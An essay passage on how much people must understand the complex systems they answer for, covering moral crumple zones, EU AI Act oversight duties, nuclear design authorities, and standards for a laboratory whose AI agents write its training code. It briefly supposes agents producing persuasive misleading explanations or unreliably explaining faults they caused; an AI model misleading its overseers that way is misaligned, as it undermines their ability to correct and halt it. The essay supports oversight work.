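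If one person had to understand each system completely, we would have to give up the telephone network, airliners and most computers, and mathematicians could not use the classification of finite simple groups. Simpler systems also aren't always safer. Airliners carry equipment that warns crews of an approaching plane and tells them whether to climb or descend, which makes the aircraft more complicated but collisions less likely. A more modest rule is to choose a design that people can understand when it works as well as the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI models.

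### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that naming a responsible person can do harm. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The blame falls on whoever happened to be nearest, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators believed that a relief valve had closed because a lamp on their panel had gone out. But the lamp showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but the panel had misled them about the valve.

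A case from self-driving cars is less clear-cut. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving and relied on the safety driver to brake, but the software did not alert her to obstacles. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had clearly neglected her job, but the job was to spend hours watching a machine that almost never required her to act, and Bainbridge had explained in 1983 that people do this badly.

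Elish's warning counts against a standard for individuals that requires only understanding. A person who signs a statement that she understands a system becomes easier to blame, whether or not she could have changed anything. Knowing every line of the software would not have given Uber's driver more time to brake. Zhu and colleagues therefore hold that accountability also requires access to the evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. But a person can have all of these and still not know when to use them, so Elish's cases do not justify requiring less understanding.

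### What two sets of rules require

Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide how much understanding to require, and from whom. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

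According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
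- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for this
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" mean that the overseer of a simple system doesn't need the same abilities as the overseer of a dangerous one. The measures also have to match the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes an earlier, stricter proposal from the same year, which would have had overseers "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The final text replaced "fully" with "properly" and added "relevant". Both versions concern what the system can and can't do, so an overseer could meet either requirement without knowing how it works inside.

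Article 14 requires the provider to make understanding possible, but an overseer might still learn nothing. A separate duty therefore falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a text from before the latest amendments, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. This partly meets Elish's concern, because an overseer with authority can do more than take the blame. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises the problem of defining when oversight is effective, and Article 14 doesn't say how to check that a person properly understands the system.

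If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, its deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The people who confirm a match don't need to understand how the system produced it.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For high-risk AI in products covered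 by other EU safety laws, they will apply from August 2028.

Nuclear regulators start from the organisation rather than the individual. A nuclear plant typically runs for 40 years or more, longer than most of its staff stay. The companies that designed its parts hand over documents when the plant opens, but much of their specialised knowledge stays with them, and they may later disappear. INSAG-19 therefore advises the operating company to set up a "design authority", an internal body that keeps the knowledge of the design and approves or rejects every change to it.

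The design authority has to know in detail why the design is as it is, which experiments it is based on and what the designers assumed. It should be able to have the design calculations repeated if necessary, and it has to rebuild any of this knowledge the company loses. It can assign parts of the plant, such as the steam generators, to outside firms known as responsible designers. But it can't delegate its overall responsibility, so it has to know enough about every part to understand what these firms tell it.

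No single employee has to know all this. ONR expects the design authority to be able "to understand the totality of the design and nuclear safety case", but recognises that this ability consists of "the collective capabilities of individual post holders". Its head keeps an overview and reports to the company's board. ONR also expects the design authority to be independent of the people who run the plant, and to have a plan for replacing anyone who is its only specialist in a subject. Its staff must still be qualified for their own jobs, so the approach combines a duty on the company with smaller duties on individuals.

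| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nuclear design authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider and the deployer of a high-risk system | The company that operates the plant |
| Who has to understand | The people who oversee the system | The company, through the combined knowledge of its staff |
| What they have to understand | Its relevant capacities and limitations, and its output | The whole design and the reasons for it |
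| What they can do | Disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Reject changes to the design and recommend stopping operations |
| How long it lasts | While the system is in use | Until the company decommissions the plant |

INSAG-19 is advisory. But the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* quotes an IAEA safety standard that calls for "a formally designated entity responsible for the safety of the plant design", and national regulators can enforce this through a plant's licence. The requirement is hard to meet for a company that runs only one or two reactors, since it needs much the same knowledge as one that runs twenty. Aviation avoids this problem by leaving most of the design knowledge with the manufacturer, though that didn't prevent the 737 MAX accidents. This arrangement is practical for thousands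 of nearly identical planes, but many nuclear plants are one of a kind.

### Three standards for an AI laboratory

Neither set of rules was written for a laboratory whose AI agents build its next model. The AI Act doesn't list writing training code as a high-risk use. Suppose agents at such a laboratory write the code, choose the training data and run the experiments, and twelve people decide what goes into the model. The agents propose 600 changes a week, and one person can study 50 of them well enough to answer what-if questions about them. The table compares three standards the laboratory could adopt. All the numbers are invented.

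| Standard | What the laboratory would have to do | Changes it could accept per week |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responsible understands the whole | All twelve people study every change | 50 |
| Everyone understands a part and its links to other parts | Each person studies the changes to one part and spends a fifth of her time on her neighbours' changes | 12 × 40 = 480 |
| The organisation can show that its people and tools together can explain, repair and stop the system | It passes regular tests of all three | No fixed limit |

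The real differences are smaller than these numbers suggest, because a person can understand a system without studying every change, just as she can understand a car without inspecting every bolt. But the choice still matters to a laboratory that is competing with others. If it adopted the whole-system standard, it would, by these numbers, give up more than nine tenths of what its agents could do.

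If the people responsible for a system had to understand all of it, nobody could approve a change without seeing how it affected everything else. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, which this standard would have prevented. Nobody could say that a problem was another department's business. Twelve people who each understood the whole system would also be hard to mislead, even for an agent that can produce a persuasive explanation of anything.

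But the laboratory probably couldn't meet the standard however slowly it worked. Even if all twelve people understood the training code perfectly, they would not understand the trained model, because nobody can yet explain in detail how a large language model arrives at most of its answers. Taken strictly, the standard would prohibit such models. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much bigger demand than asking managers to know what they are signing. The laboratory could instead ask everyone to understand the main stages of the work and how they depend on each other, which is achievable and useful but would leave out details such as the single sensor.

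Asking people to understand one part of a system and its links to the rest is closer to how engineers already work. The laboratory can test each person on her own part, and everyone knows who answers for what. It also suits the way teams catch mistakes. Hutchins's sailors noticed each other's errors because they knew the neighbouring jobs.

But some dangers arise from a combination of three or more parts, as on the 737 MAX, rather than from any one link. Twelve parts form 66 pairs but 220 groups of three, and the laboratory can't assign a person to each group. Agents can also change the boundaries between parts. If they reorganise the code every month, somebody has to keep updating the record of who understands what, and that person nearly needs an overview of the whole.

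The organisational standard doesn't depend on such a map. An examiner could secretly corrupt some of the training data and see whether the staff, with their tools, can explain why the model has changed, restore an earlier version and halt every agent. She could then repeat the exercise without the agent that wrote the code, since an agent that caused a fault may not explain it reliably. This standard tests what the public most needs the laboratory to do, and a laboratory can't pass it with a signature alone. It also allows systems that are too large for one person to understand, as nuclear regulators do.

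A critic will say that the laboratory could pass with tools alone, while its people merely relay what the agents report. If the agents then all made the same mistake, nobody would notice. A stop button is useless unless somebody recognises when to press it. If the organisation as a whole is responsible, the problem of many hands also returns. The laboratory can partly answer this objection by requiring people to give some of the explanations themselves. It could also set up a design authority, separate from the teams trying to finish the model, with the power to reject changes.

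However, the nuclear model would not transfer easily. A responsible designer takes on a formal duty to keep its knowledge of the steam generators for as long as the plant needs it. An agent can't take on such a duty, so the laboratory would have to keep all the knowledge itself. It would also have to keep that knowledge current for a system that may change more in a week than a nuclear plant does in years.

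The laboratory can combine these standards. It could meet the organisational standard as a company, expect each of the twelve to understand a part and its links, and have the people who may have to halt the agents at short notice practise doing so regularly. Whoever approves the model's release should at least meet the tracing condition, which doesn't require knowing how each piece of code works. But if the laboratory can't tell that person what the model is capable of, nobody meets the condition or is in a position to answer for the release.

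### If people are no longer needed to catch errors

Most of these arguments assume that people who understand a system can prevent some of its mistakes. If agents become so reliable that human checks add nothing, this assumption will no longer hold, and the reasons for requiring understanding will change. Zhu and colleagues consider this possibility and distinguish four purposes of human understanding. The last column of the table applies them to the laboratory.

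| Purpose | What understanding is for | If agents find and fix every fault better than people |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency | Working out what to pursue | Remains, because people still have to decide what kind of model they want |
| Effective action | Achieving an accepted goal, including by finding and correcting faults | Mostly disappears for repairs, but people still have to know how to use the model and what its limits are |
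| Collective governance | Knowing who decides, who bears the risks and who is accountable | Remains, because reliable code doesn't settle whose interests come first |
| Epistemic value | Understanding for its own sake | Remains for anyone who is curious |

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary material for storing energy. Automated tests have shown that it works within certain limits, and more human checking would not improve the decision to use it. But the material slowly degrades, and two explanations for this fit the records equally well. Operators only have to apply the limits and recognise when to call a specialist. Scientists want to know which explanation is right, so they look for an experiment for which the two predict different results. They may do this even if the answer won't change how anyone uses the material.

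The remaining purposes call for a different kind of understanding from the one needed to catch errors. To decide whether the next model should be cheaper or more cautious, a board member has to understand the consequences of each choice, but not the training code. The same is true of a member of the public who wants to know who would bear the risks. Someone might study the code out of curiosity, but curiosity can't justify a duty to study it. If agents did make human checks unnecessary, responsible people would still have to understand a good deal about the laboratory's goals and the effects of its models, but much less about how the models work.

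People would first have to establish that the agents were that reliable. A laboratory that asked the agents would be relying on the judgement it was trying to assess. Somebody has to decide which tests are good enough, what counts as an error and whether the tests cover the situations that matter, which requires understanding the system fairly well. The conclusion also might not hold for the next model.

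Not every piece of work has to wait until someone understands it. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an automated service install a repair that has passed its checks, while an engineer separately reconstructs the fault and tries her own repairs. She has to show what she has learned before the next decision that depends on it. They warn that the pressure to produce can postpone this learning indefinitely, so someone has to be in charge of making sure it happens.
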